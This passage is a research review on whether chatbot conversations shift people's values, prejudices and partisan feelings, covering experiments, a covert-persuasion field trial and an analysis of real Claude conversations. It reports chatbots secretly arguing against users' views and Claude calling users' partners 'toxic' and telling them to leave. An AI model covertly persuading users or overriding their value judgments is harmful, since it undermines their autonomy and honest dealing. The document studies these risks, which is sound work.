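In each dilemma, the person's own wishes conflict with what they owe others. Participants gave their advice alone for the first dilemma, after talking with the chatbot or reading the text for the second, and alone again for the third. The order of the dilemmas varied. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a third of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire.

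Unlike the chatbots that Teng and colleagues used, these had no verdict to argue for. They were instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or settling the question, and their instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main things worth weighing, and participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The control group saw the same screen, with the same "Thinking partner" label, but read a text of about 350 words, written with help from three AI models, that only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

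### The personal-focus score

Rahman and colleagues sorted the values into four groups. Openness to change (O) covers independence, excitement and pleasure, and self-enhancement (E) covers power and achievement. Conservation (C) covers security, conformity and tradition, and self-transcendence (T) covers benevolence and universalism. They then calculated

personal focus = (4·O + 3·E)/7 − (5·C + 5·T)/10.

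The first half is a person's average rating for values that serve their own interests, and the second half is their average for values that concern other people and the social order. The multipliers are the numbers of portraits in each group. A score of zero means the two groups matter equally to the person.

Suppose Ruth takes part, and her average ratings on the six-point scale are 4.0 for openness, 3.0 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 4.6 for self-transcendence. Her score is

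(16 + 9)/7 − (21 + 23)/10 = 3.57 − 4.40 = −0.83.

She then discusses the job offer with ChatGPT. This time she rates each of the three portraits about power and achievement one step higher, and everything else the same as before:

(16 + 12)/7 − (21 + 23)/10 = 4.00 − 4.40 = −0.40.

Talking with ChatGPT raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with reading the text (d = 0.51). Claude raised them by 0.38 points (d = 0.46) and Gemini by 0.31 (d = 0.37), but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

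Subtracting each person's average rating from all their scores, as Schwartz recommends, doesn't change this result, because it lowers both halves of the formula equally. But the subtraction can make one value seem to fall when another rises, and it did affect the separate scores. Self-transcendence appeared to fall after the conversations, but participants' raw ratings of it had fallen by 0.2 points at most. They cared about other people about as much as before, but more about getting ahead.

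### One dilemma later

By the third questionnaire, the chat groups differed from the control group by −0.06 to 0.08 points, depending on the model. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

The chat groups' scores didn't return all the way to their starting level, though. They fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points after the second dilemma, while the control group's scores rose by 0.11, so the control group's rise accounted for about a third of the closing of the gap. Giving advice on several such dilemmas may slightly increase everyone's personal focus. None of the chat groups' remaining rise can be credited to the chatbots, since the scores of people who never talked with one ended at the same level.

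With groups of 50, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect. But the results for all three models were close to zero, which makes a large effect unlikely.

The timing is harder to interpret because participants also read about a new problem and wrote advice on it during the third stage. That stage took most people about six minutes, and the median session lasted 29 minutes. The shift may have faded by itself, or the new dilemma may have brought other values to mind. If the dilemma was responsible, someone who talks with a chatbot and then washes the dishes might stay more focused on personal success for the rest of the evening. Giving some participants the last questionnaire after a quiet break, without a third dilemma, would distinguish between the two explanations.

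The values of the German peace activists whom Smallenbroek and colleagues followed changed by less than 0.4 standard deviations in 18 years. The chatbot conversations produced a shift of about the same size in ten minutes, but it was gone by the next dilemma, so the chatbots probably changed what people were thinking about at the time rather than their lasting priorities.

### Was it the chatbot?

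The study has two strengths that most of the others lack. It used a standard questionnaire about values in general, with no questions about jobs or leases. Participants also had little reason to give polite answers, because nobody was trying to persuade them and they didn't know the study was about changes in values.

The reason the conversations had this effect is less clear. People in the chat groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma, compared with about 9 in the control group, so they had longer to think about a conflict between a person's interests and duties. They also had to type their thoughts, and the chatbot could raise considerations that the fixed text left out. Talking to a friend or writing in a notebook for ten minutes might have had the same effect.

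Rahman and colleagues think the models' own leanings are the most plausible explanation to start with. Other researchers have found that commercial models' answers tend to reflect the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put more weight on independence and achievement. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, which is consistent with this explanation. But the three groups also had the same dilemmas, opening question and extra minutes, which might also explain the similarity. Researchers could test the explanation by instructing one chatbot to dwell on family and another to dwell on careers, while keeping everything else the same.

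Another possibility is that participants persuaded themselves by coming to believe the advice they had written. That advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. If self-persuasion explained the shift, however, the people who borrowed the most should have shifted the most, and they didn't.

How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot made no measurable difference either. The control group, whose priorities hardly changed, rated its text almost as favourably as other participants did. Users therefore can't rely on feeling distrust to notice when a conversation is affecting their priorities.

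### Moving together without becoming alike

Rahman and colleagues found no sign that talking with a chatbot made people's values more alike, which could happen if millions of people ask the same few models for advice. On average, people moved towards personal focus, but they started from different points, and their rankings stayed as varied as before. The written advice didn't become more alike either. It depended almost entirely on which dilemma people were discussing and hardly at all on whether they had talked with a chatbot.

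One difference did appear, but only at the third questionnaire. Some people have pronounced priorities, such as rating achievement far above everything else, while others rate everything about the same. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with a chatbot had become more alike in how pronounced their priorities were, though not in which values they put first. This was partly because the control group had become more varied. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it, because it is strange for an effect to appear only after its supposed cause has gone.

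### How a passing shift can decide a choice

A shift that lasts for a quarter of an hour sounds harmless, but people often ask for advice just before they decide something.

Lena, for example, has the job offer from the first dilemma. On the six-point scale, she rates the importance of success at 4 and of her relationship at 5. She thinks the job would advance her career by 0.7 and harm the relationship by 0.6, on a scale where 1 is as much as she can imagine. The case for going scores 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and the case for staying 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, so she stays.

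Suppose talking it over with a chatbot raises her rating of success from 4 to 4.5 for the next half hour, about as much as self-enhancement rose in the experiment. The case for going is then worth 4.5 × 0.7 = 3.15, so she accepts the job before dinner. By the time her rating is back to 4 the next morning, she has already signed the contract.

The same shift wouldn't have changed her decision if the new job had been only slightly better than her old one, scoring 0.5 instead of 0.7. The case for going would have risen from 2.0 to 2.25, still well below 3.0. A temporary shift changes only close decisions, but those are the ones people are most likely to want help with.

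Rahman and colleagues didn't score which way the advice leaned, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened in their experiment. Participants were also advising strangers. People may think longer about their own lives, and someone who sleeps on a decision gives her usual priorities time to return. But she may also ask the chatbot the same question again over the next few days. Even if her priorities recovered each time, she would be making her decisions in the half hour before they did.

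Some decisions also change the person who makes them. In the new city, Lena works longer hours among ambitious colleagues, and the relationship ends. Five years later, success may really matter more to her than it used to. Her new job and friends would have changed her values, long after the conversation that led her to move had stopped affecting her directly.

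## Experiments on prejudice and partisan identity

Feelings toward a group and support for its rights can change separately. A man who feels uneasy around transgender people may still vote for a law that protects their jobs, while someone fond of a transgender niece may vote against it. Either can also change without affecting which groups a person belongs to. Warmth toward a group is an attitude, and support for its rights may express a moral commitment, but only a change in how people see their own groups is a change of identity.

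### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The best evidence that a short conversation can reduce prejudice comes from an experiment with human canvassers in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and campaigners feared a backlash. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) randomly assigned voters to a doorstep conversation about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers used a method called deep canvassing. They asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, then encouraged them to see how transgender people might feel. The conversations took about ten minutes, and 501 voters came to the door.

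On a scale from 0 to 100, voters who had discussed transgender people felt about 10 points warmer toward them than voters who had discussed recycling. The first group was still more accepting three months later. By comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters were unlikely to be answering out of politeness, because the questions appeared among dozens on other subjects in what looked like a general university opinion survey.

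The evidence on rights is weaker. In the first two follow-ups, the groups didn't differ in their support for the anti-discrimination law, perhaps because many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant. Once the survey defined the word, those who had discussed the subject supported the law by 0.36 points more on a scale from −3 to +3. They also remained more supportive after watching an advertisement that attacked such laws. At three months the difference was 0.30 points, which is only just statistically significant on a lenient, one-sided test.

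Kalla said that some people's feelings changed a lot and others' hardly changed, according to WGBH's *study finds deep conversations can reduce transgender prejudice* (2016). But even a large change in warmth doesn't require people to adopt a new principle. Many of these voters probably already believed that nobody should suffer for being different, but had never applied the idea to transgender people.

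### The same subject with a chatbot

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build a chatbot modelled on deep canvassing. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk with it about transgender rights or to have no conversation. They gave the chatbot each person's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and instructed it to appeal to the values that mattered most to that person. For example, it might mention medical associations' recommendations to someone who valued authority, or the sanctity of human life to someone who valued purity.

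The table gives the chatbot's effects after adjustments for people who dropped out. Warmth is in points from 0 to 100, and the other two outcomes are in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people | 3.9 | 1.7* |
| Support for their rights | 0.09 | 0.09* |
| Willingness to act, such as by signing a petition | 0.23 | 0.04* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

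Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded considerably within a week. Warmth and willingness to act did fade, but the estimate for rights didn't shrink. It became uncertain because only 1,155 people returned, so the experiment can't show whether that small effect lasted. Willingness to act may have fallen because people were initially agreeing to a request they had just heard, since the chatbot had instructions to finish by suggesting some action.

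Even the immediate effects are less certain than in Miami. About 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot quit before the end of the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the most hostile people quit, those who stayed would look more supportive even if the chatbot had changed nobody's mind. Under the researchers' worst-case assumptions about who quit, only the increase in willingness to act is still clear. Some people may also have given answers they thought would please the chatbot, which the control group had no reason to do because it didn't talk to one.

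The chatbot wasn't very good at matching its arguments to people's values. It stressed fairness most in about 90% of conversations, and in 16% it relied on neither of the person's top two values. People whose conversations matched their values better warmed more at first, but not a week later.

Crabtree and colleagues didn't compare the chatbot with human canvassers, so it's unclear why the effect on warmth was smaller than in Miami. In a conversation they reproduce, the chatbot asks whether the participant knows any transgender people, but then mostly states principles and asks whether the participant agrees. This may explain the smaller effect, because agreeing that everyone deserves respect takes less thought than remembering a time when one was treated without respect.

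### Correcting a picture of the other party

Many Americans dislike supporters of the other party partly because they have a wrong idea of them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. Some Democrats then questioned a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Afterwards, they rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 on average, compared with 17 among Democrats who had instead debated cats and dogs with a chatbot.

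A new belief could explain this. Suppose Joan, a Democrat, values concern for nature in other people at +5 and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a typical Republican has it. In the expectancy-value formula, this adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to her attitude toward Republicans. If the chatbot raises her estimate to 0.6, the formula adds 3 instead. Joan now likes Republicans more, but she values concern for nature as much as before. In a related study without a control group, people whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also tended to warm more toward that party.

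In another experiment, with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth ratings by 9.8 points, but a week later the difference was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. In an analysis better suited to the many ratings near the bottom of the scale, about a fifth of the effect remained.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, also studied people's feelings toward their own party. In their experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot claimed to be a Democrat or a Republican, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The comparison group talked with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party and agreed with them.

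People who talked with a member of the other party who agreed with them felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party, while those who talked with a member of their own party who disagreed felt 2.3 points cooler toward their own. Part of the 2.3-point difference may come from the comparison group feeling warmer, since they had just heard someone from their own party agree with them. The conversations changed how people felt about the parties but hardly moved their positions on the issue.

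At least a month later, only one of these effects remained. People who had met the dissenting party member still thought their party's views were further from their own than the comparison group did. The difference had shrunk from 5.4 points to 3.9, so 73% of it persisted. This is a belief about what other party members think, and beliefs have also lasted well in other experiments. It might loosen a person's attachment to the party over time, or make the party easier to stay in, because members evidently don't all have to agree.

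### Closer opinions without more respect

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether people who disagree less also think better of each other. They ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position, in a single message or a conversation. Opinions moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the other side in nearly every version.

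Participants also said whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, none of the versions clearly increased this respect. On schools, only the two conversational versions did. Argyle and colleagues point out that in many of those conversations the AI had argued for tolerating different views, so it was partly trying to persuade people to be tolerant. The questions were about respect, and someone can lack respect for opponents without wanting to take away their rights.

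Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found a similar gap between opinions and feelings. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans talked with a chatbot about support for Ukraine. The chatbot argued to some of them that aid should stay at its current level, and just discussed the subject with the others. The first group's opinions became more moderate, and the effect remained a month later in a survey designed to look unrelated. People also said they understood their opponents better, but they didn't like them more or think their opponents' moral values were more similar to their own.

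In the second experiment, on immigration, people talked with an AI or a person, or read a list of arguments. After talking with the AI, people agreed slightly more that their opponents shared their moral values (2.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale). This is a change in a belief about other people's values, not in the participants' own values. Participants could then give part of a dollar to someone from the other side. All three groups gave 20 to 25 cents on average, with no reliable difference between them. But every group had received arguments for moderation, so it is unknown whether people would have given less without them.

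### Arguing for one's own side

According to self-persuasion theories, people who argue against their own view should come to see more merit in the other side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had Americans argue with a chatbot for or against their own position on an issue, such as postal voting. A few wrote essays instead. Of the 527 participants, 350 returned two weeks later to do the same with a new issue.

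At first, people who had defended their own view changed more than those who had played devil's advocate. The gap between their ratings of the two camps shrank more (d = 0.21), and their opinions moved further toward the other side, probably because they had heard a chatbot argue the opposing case. Those who played devil's advocate heard an eloquent chatbot defend what they already believed, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

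Two weeks later, the people who had defended their own view were as divided in their feelings as before, but this time they rated people on the two sides of a different issue. The warmth may have faded, or it may never have spread beyond opponents on the first issue. These participants' opinions on three issues the conversation hadn't covered didn't change either.

The results fit self-persuasion slightly better in one respect. Two weeks later, people who had argued against their own view said they were a little more inclined to see things from other people's perspective in general (d = 0.17). A general habit like this is closer to a deep value than a rating of one group. However, Zhu and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and the comparison group of essay writers had only ten people.

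Zhu and colleagues also measured political intolerance and support for democratic norms. Intolerance fell during the first session but returned to its original level by the second. Support for democratic norms fell among people who had argued their own side, compared with the small group who had written essays defending theirs. Both results are hard to interpret because, before the conversations, 44% of answers on democratic norms were at the top of the scale and 40% of those on intolerance were at the bottom, which left more room for scores to worsen than to improve.

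### Who counts as "us"

Neither these experiments nor those on candidate preference report whether anyone stopped identifying as a Democrat or a Republican. Researchers used party membership to recruit participants or sort them into groups, then asked about their feelings and opinions. Feeling 2.3 points cooler toward one's party is a much smaller change than leaving it, and party loyalty was more stable than anything else Converse measured.

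*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) came closer to testing a change of identity. In the study, 658 white Americans talked with GPT-4o. It presented immigrants from Latin America to one group as fellow Americans, to a second as both American and Latin American, and to a third as culturally separate. A control group talked with it about technology.

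Compared with the control group, people in the first two groups became less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, but no more likely to value diversity. The conversations had no clear effect on their behaviour, which the researchers measured partly by whether people signed up for emails from organizations that help immigrants. People whose chatbot had stressed a shared American identity did say they were more willing to act. Jeboda and colleagues measured all this right after the conversation, when the desired answer was probably easy to guess.

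If the change was sincere, these participants changed their view of who counts as American, a group they already belonged to and still belonged to afterward. This change could still matter a great deal, since people tend to treat members of their own group better. But it may also rest on a belief, such as that immigrants face the same problems at work as everyone else, in which case it would depend on that belief being true.

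### Warmth without action

Feeling ten points warmer toward a group isn't in itself a moral commitment, but someone whose behavior stays the same may still have changed more deeply. Most people rarely get a chance to do anything for or against transgender people, and someone who already treats everyone fairly has no reason to give a political opponent extra money.

One AI experiment found a change in a choice with real consequences. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,069 people chat for five minutes, then offered them a choice between talking with a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and spending the same time contemplating their own death. Of those who had talked with a chatbot playing a political opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs. Participants had to do what they chose, so politeness is unlikely to explain the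 difference. But they may just have learned that such conversations are less unpleasant than they had feared. Three minutes is also a small sacrifice, and the researchers didn't test whether people would make the same choice a week later.

None of the AI experiments corrected what the chatbot had said, and here a correction might not help to separate beliefs from values. The chatbot that played a Republican expressed less enthusiasm for green products than real Republicans do, though it was still closer to the truth than most Democrats' guesses. Telling Joan that real Republicans are more enthusiastic than the chatbot suggested should make her like them even more, whether her warmth came from a belief or from something deeper.

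Only the Miami canvassing combined a large change in warmth with months of follow-up and a well-hidden purpose, but its results concern one group and one law. Warmth toward a group may also be a poor measure of commitment to a principle. A lawyer shows her commitment to free speech more clearly by defending people she despises than by defending friends, whom she may defend only out of fondness. If a chatbot gives people a new commitment to equal treatment, they should also become more willing to protect groups that it never mentioned and that they still dislike.

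## Field experiments and records of everyday chatbot use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers asked people to talk with a chatbot about an assigned subject. Outside experiments, people use chatbots for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a holiday, and politics and morality come up only now and then. Trials that last for weeks and analyses of real conversations come closer to everyday use.

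### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

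Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 30, these shifts would be about 1 point and 11 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the three groups were about the same size, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.034, so the hidden arguments may have had no effect. But with groups that large, an effect half the size of the open conversation's should have shown up.

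Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users to engage with open attempts to persuade them. This is reasonable for elections, which depend on the average effect. It is less clear why the hidden arguments had so little effect.

### Receiving an argument and accepting it

To be persuaded, a person first has to receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used these two steps to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In simplified form:

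average effect = share who receive the argument × effect on those who receive it

Everyone who had the open conversation received the argument, but in the hidden-argument group, only people who happened to discuss the policy could receive it. If one in ten did, the effect on them must have been 0.34, since 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034. The hidden arguments would then have been nearly as persuasive as the open ones to the people who received them. If everyone in the group discussed the policy, the effect on each person was only 0.034. Only in this second case would the result show that people can receive hidden arguments for weeks and hardly change their minds.

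Other differences favoured the open conversation. Every message in it could address the policy, while a hidden argument had to fit into an answer to another question and probably contained fewer facts. The open conversation also came after the ordinary use, so it was probably still fresh when people gave their answers. In the trials against elite debaters, only about 14% of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later. If the same share of Kalla's 0.36 remained, it would be 0.05, not much more than the effect of the hidden arguments. Some people may also have answered politely after the open conversation, while those who hadn't noticed the hidden arguments had no reason to.

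### Values come up more often than policies

A chatbot user might ask about a particular economic policy once in eight weeks, or never, but everyday questions about a job offer, a child's homework or an elderly father's care involve weighing values such as success, family and duty. If the hidden arguments failed mainly because users rarely raised the relevant topics, that obstacle would matter much less for arguments about values.

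More openings can add up to a bigger change only if each conversation leaves something behind. Suppose each conversation makes a value *s* points more important, and a share *r* of any increase is left by the next conversation. After many conversations, the increase levels off at

*s* + *sr* + *sr*² + … = *s*/(1 − *r*).

Rahman and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot raised personal focus by about 0.4 points, but they detected no effect one dilemma later. If none of the effect carries over to the next conversation (*r* = 0), repeated conversations change a person no more than one does. But the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a remaining effect of 0.2 points. In that case *r* would be 0.5, and the increase from repeated conversations would level off at 0.8 points, twice the effect of a single conversation. In everyday life, though, the next conversation may come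 a day later instead of six minutes later, which gives the effect more time to fade.

Kalla's chatbot also always pushed against the user's own view. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to do this and often agrees with its users, so it may be more likely to strengthen the values they already have. Family, colleagues and habits influence people's values every day, whether or not they use a chatbot.

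Kalla's result therefore doesn't settle whether months of chatbot use can change values. Researchers could test this by giving one group a chatbot that emphasizes careers whenever a personal decision comes up, and another group a chatbot that emphasizes family. Participants would fill in Schwartz's questionnaire before the trial and again some months after it, in a seemingly unrelated survey.

### Four conversations in four weeks

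*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, a study in which 770 Italian adults each had four conversations at one-week intervals. Each person discussed the same topic every time (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) with one of four models. They began by writing at least 50 words about their position, and each conversation lasted ten rounds.

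After each conversation, participants rated how strong their original arguments were and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also rated how human the chatbot seemed, and divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Most people's ratings changed little from week to week, typically by about 10 points out of 100, and those who were highly convinced of their original arguments rarely became unconvinced. Yet many participants gave fairly high ratings for how much the conversation had changed their views. Carrillo and colleagues suggest treating these latter ratings as a sense of having been influenced, which may not reflect a stable change of belief.

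The stability of participants' convictions is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Participants first rated their arguments after the first conversation, so the study could not detect a lasting change during that conversation. Everyone talked with an AI, so there was no control group to show how much ratings drift without AI conversations. Of the 2,545 people originally invited, only 814 completed all four conversations, and people who found the chatbot annoying or unconvincing may have been more likely to stop.

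Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of who reported a change of opinion. People who were more agreeable, more outgoing or fonder of hard thinking also tended to report more change. In the best statistical model, personal and conversational characteristics together accounted for about a third of the variation in people's answers.

These results don't justify the "only" in the study's title. An agreeable person who trusts AI may just be more willing to tell researchers that an AI changed their mind. In *Just the Facts*, conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs even among people with low trust in AI.

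The study also provides little evidence about deep values. Someone can change their mind about climate policy without caring more or less about nature, and dividing a hypothetical €100 involves no sacrifice.

### Asking Claude for a verdict

*Who's in Charge?* examined what people ask for when no researcher is directing them, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

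One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which users hand moral judgments over to the AI. It has four levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users work out what they value and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | Users sometimes ask for the AI's opinion but keep the final say |
| Moderate | Users regularly ask the AI to decide what is right or wrong |
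| Severe | Users systematically leave moral judgments to the AI and may say they trust only its guidance |

Severe value judgment distortion potential appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations, less often than severe "reality distortion", such as confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these figures would mean between 10,000 and 76,000 severe cases of value judgment distortion potential daily. The estimate is rough because Claude's ratings on a four-level scale were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level difference can turn "moderate" into "severe".

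About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

Users typically asked Claude to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, and users rarely objected.

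Much of this concerns beliefs and moral judgments more than deep values. A woman who accepts that her boyfriend is manipulative has a new belief about him, but may always have disapproved of manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that a judgment of someone's character can fall under either reality or values.

They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. Companies that train chatbots to win approval could therefore also be training them to give verdicts. But when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training, it neither clearly favoured nor discouraged such responses. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would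 have rated a more restrained answer.

Moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations over the year to late 2025. This may be because chatbots changed, users became more willing to confide in them, or different people were leaving ratings.

### What a log leaves out

Records of everyday chatbot use have an advantage over experiments because the users had their own reasons for asking and weren't trying to please a researcher. But researchers can't tell from what users typed whether their values changed, or by how much.

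Lena asks a chatbot whether it would be selfish to move to another city for a job. It tells her that she owes it to herself, and she replies, "You're right, thank you." She may have already made up her mind and just wanted support. The answer may have persuaded her about this one job. Or it may be the fiftieth such answer she has had in a year, and she now puts her own success first in everything. Only the last would be a change in her value priorities, but the log of this conversation would look the same in all three cases.

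The researchers also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of the December conversations and actions in 0.018%, such as users who sent a message Claude had written and later said "it wasn't me". They found no distorted value judgments, but they warn that this doesn't show there were none, because their method could detect one only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The separate set of rated conversations did contain some distorted value judgments, and users tended to rate those conversations poorly, probably because many involved regret.

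Looking for regret is a reasonable way to find people who acted against their values, but it will miss people whose values changed. If Lena has come to care most about success, she will be glad she moved.

Signs of actual distortion were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. This fits Kelman's idea of identification, in which people accept a view because it is part of an important relationship. But people in distress may be both more likely to become attached and easier to influence, which could produce the same pattern, and the logs aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The study also analysed each conversation on its own, so it couldn't detect a change that builds up over months.

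### The missing effect on elections

Chatbots are persuasive in experiments, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that their influence isn't visible in the world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

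Some campaigns also had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted. Foreign influence operations have done no better, according to Tadepalli. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none reached a real audience of any size.

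Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention, while voters can ignore a message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also says it is hard to get people's attention and harder to change a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful for a campaign, but much less dramatic than the experimental results.

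The election results are weak evidence. An advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation, so its failure reveals little about whether conversations persuade people. There was also no control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns used the text messages partly to hear from voters, so the messages weren't purely a test of persuasion either. The low reply rate is more informative, and Kalla's trial, which used random assignment, supports the same conclusion.

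But election studies mostly test brief contact with strangers who didn't ask for it. Someone who has consulted the same chatbot every evening for two years starts the conversation herself, wants an answer and may trust the one she gets. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that voters now get information from chatbots and that campaigns are learning to shape the answers.

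Brief advice about people's own lives can change what they do. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026, some of whom talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, although their understanding of economics hardly changed. They may already have wanted to protect their savings but not known how, in which case they changed their behaviour without changing their values.

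Kalla's trial also partly tests long use, since people had the chatbot for eight weeks. But it covered one policy, and eight weeks may be too short for someone to rely on a chatbot as they would on an old friend. So the lack of an effect on elections doesn't rule out that long use influences values, but there is no direct evidence yet that it does.

### Who has taken part

Many participants in AI persuasion experiments are paid volunteers from online survey panels. Carrillo and colleagues recruited from one such panel, and Gorodnichenko and Heil from another. These volunteers are used to answering questions for strangers and may have little in common with the people who rely on chatbots most. *Who's in Charge?* covers real users, but only users of Claude, and its researchers expect the rates to differ for other chatbots.

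Mitchell and colleagues list five controlled studies of chatbot use that lasted three to twelve weeks. The studies measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy, emotional dependence and how people saw their relationships. None of the outcomes Mitchell and colleagues describe is a change in people's general values.

Trials are also too small to find rare effects. If long use profoundly changed the values of one person in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would probably not include a single case. The same rate among the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week in 2025 would mean 80,000 cases. Reports of users who developed delusions may describe rare cases of this kind, but a trial's average result can't confirm or rule them out.

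None of the trials discussed so far was designed to study politicians, senior officials or company executives. Their values matter more than most people's because their decisions affect many others. Wei Dai's worry about AI safety is partly about the people who direct powerful AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* cites a report that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches, which is work that involves values. In the co-writing experiments, people's opinions moved towards the side a slanted assistant favoured, but those participants were writing short posts for a study.

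It is hard to guess whether a minister would be easier or harder to influence. Ministers usually have firm views, as well as advisers and opponents who will challenge a bad argument. But they also have to decide on many subjects they know little about, often in a hurry, and experiments suggest that people are easiest to persuade when they don't have strong opinions. A trial could randomly assign willing local councillors to assistants that emphasize different values, such as thrift or equality, when summarizing the same proposals. Researchers could compare how the councillors voted on other proposals that the assistants had never summarized.

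## Religious conversion and cult recruitment

The chatbot trials lasted a few months at most, and none has shown anyone changing what they live for. Religious conversion is the best-studied case of adults doing that. Some converts hand over their wages, leave their families and spend all their free time on a cause they hadn't heard of a year earlier. To change people that much, a chatbot would probably have to do some of the things that bring about a conversion.

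### Seven conditions

In 1959 a Korean missionary came to the American West Coast to spread the teachings of Sun Myung Moon, whose followers expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Her small group began the Unification Church in America. Two sociologists observed it from early 1962 to mid-1963, when it had 21 converts. They also interviewed the converts' families and workmates, and people who had shown interest but not joined.

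Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, concluded that people converted only when seven conditions came together:

1. They had felt frustrated or under strain for a long time.
2. They understood their problems in religious terms and not in psychiatric or political ones.
3. Ordinary churches hadn't satisfied them, and they had come to see themselves as religious seekers.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a failed business or the end of their studies.
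5. They had or formed a close bond with a member.
6. They had no close ties outside the group, or none that held them back.
7. They spent time with committed members every day.

Each of the seven conditions filters out some of those who remain. If half the people dropped out at each one, only about 8 in 1,000 would meet all seven (1,000/2⁷).

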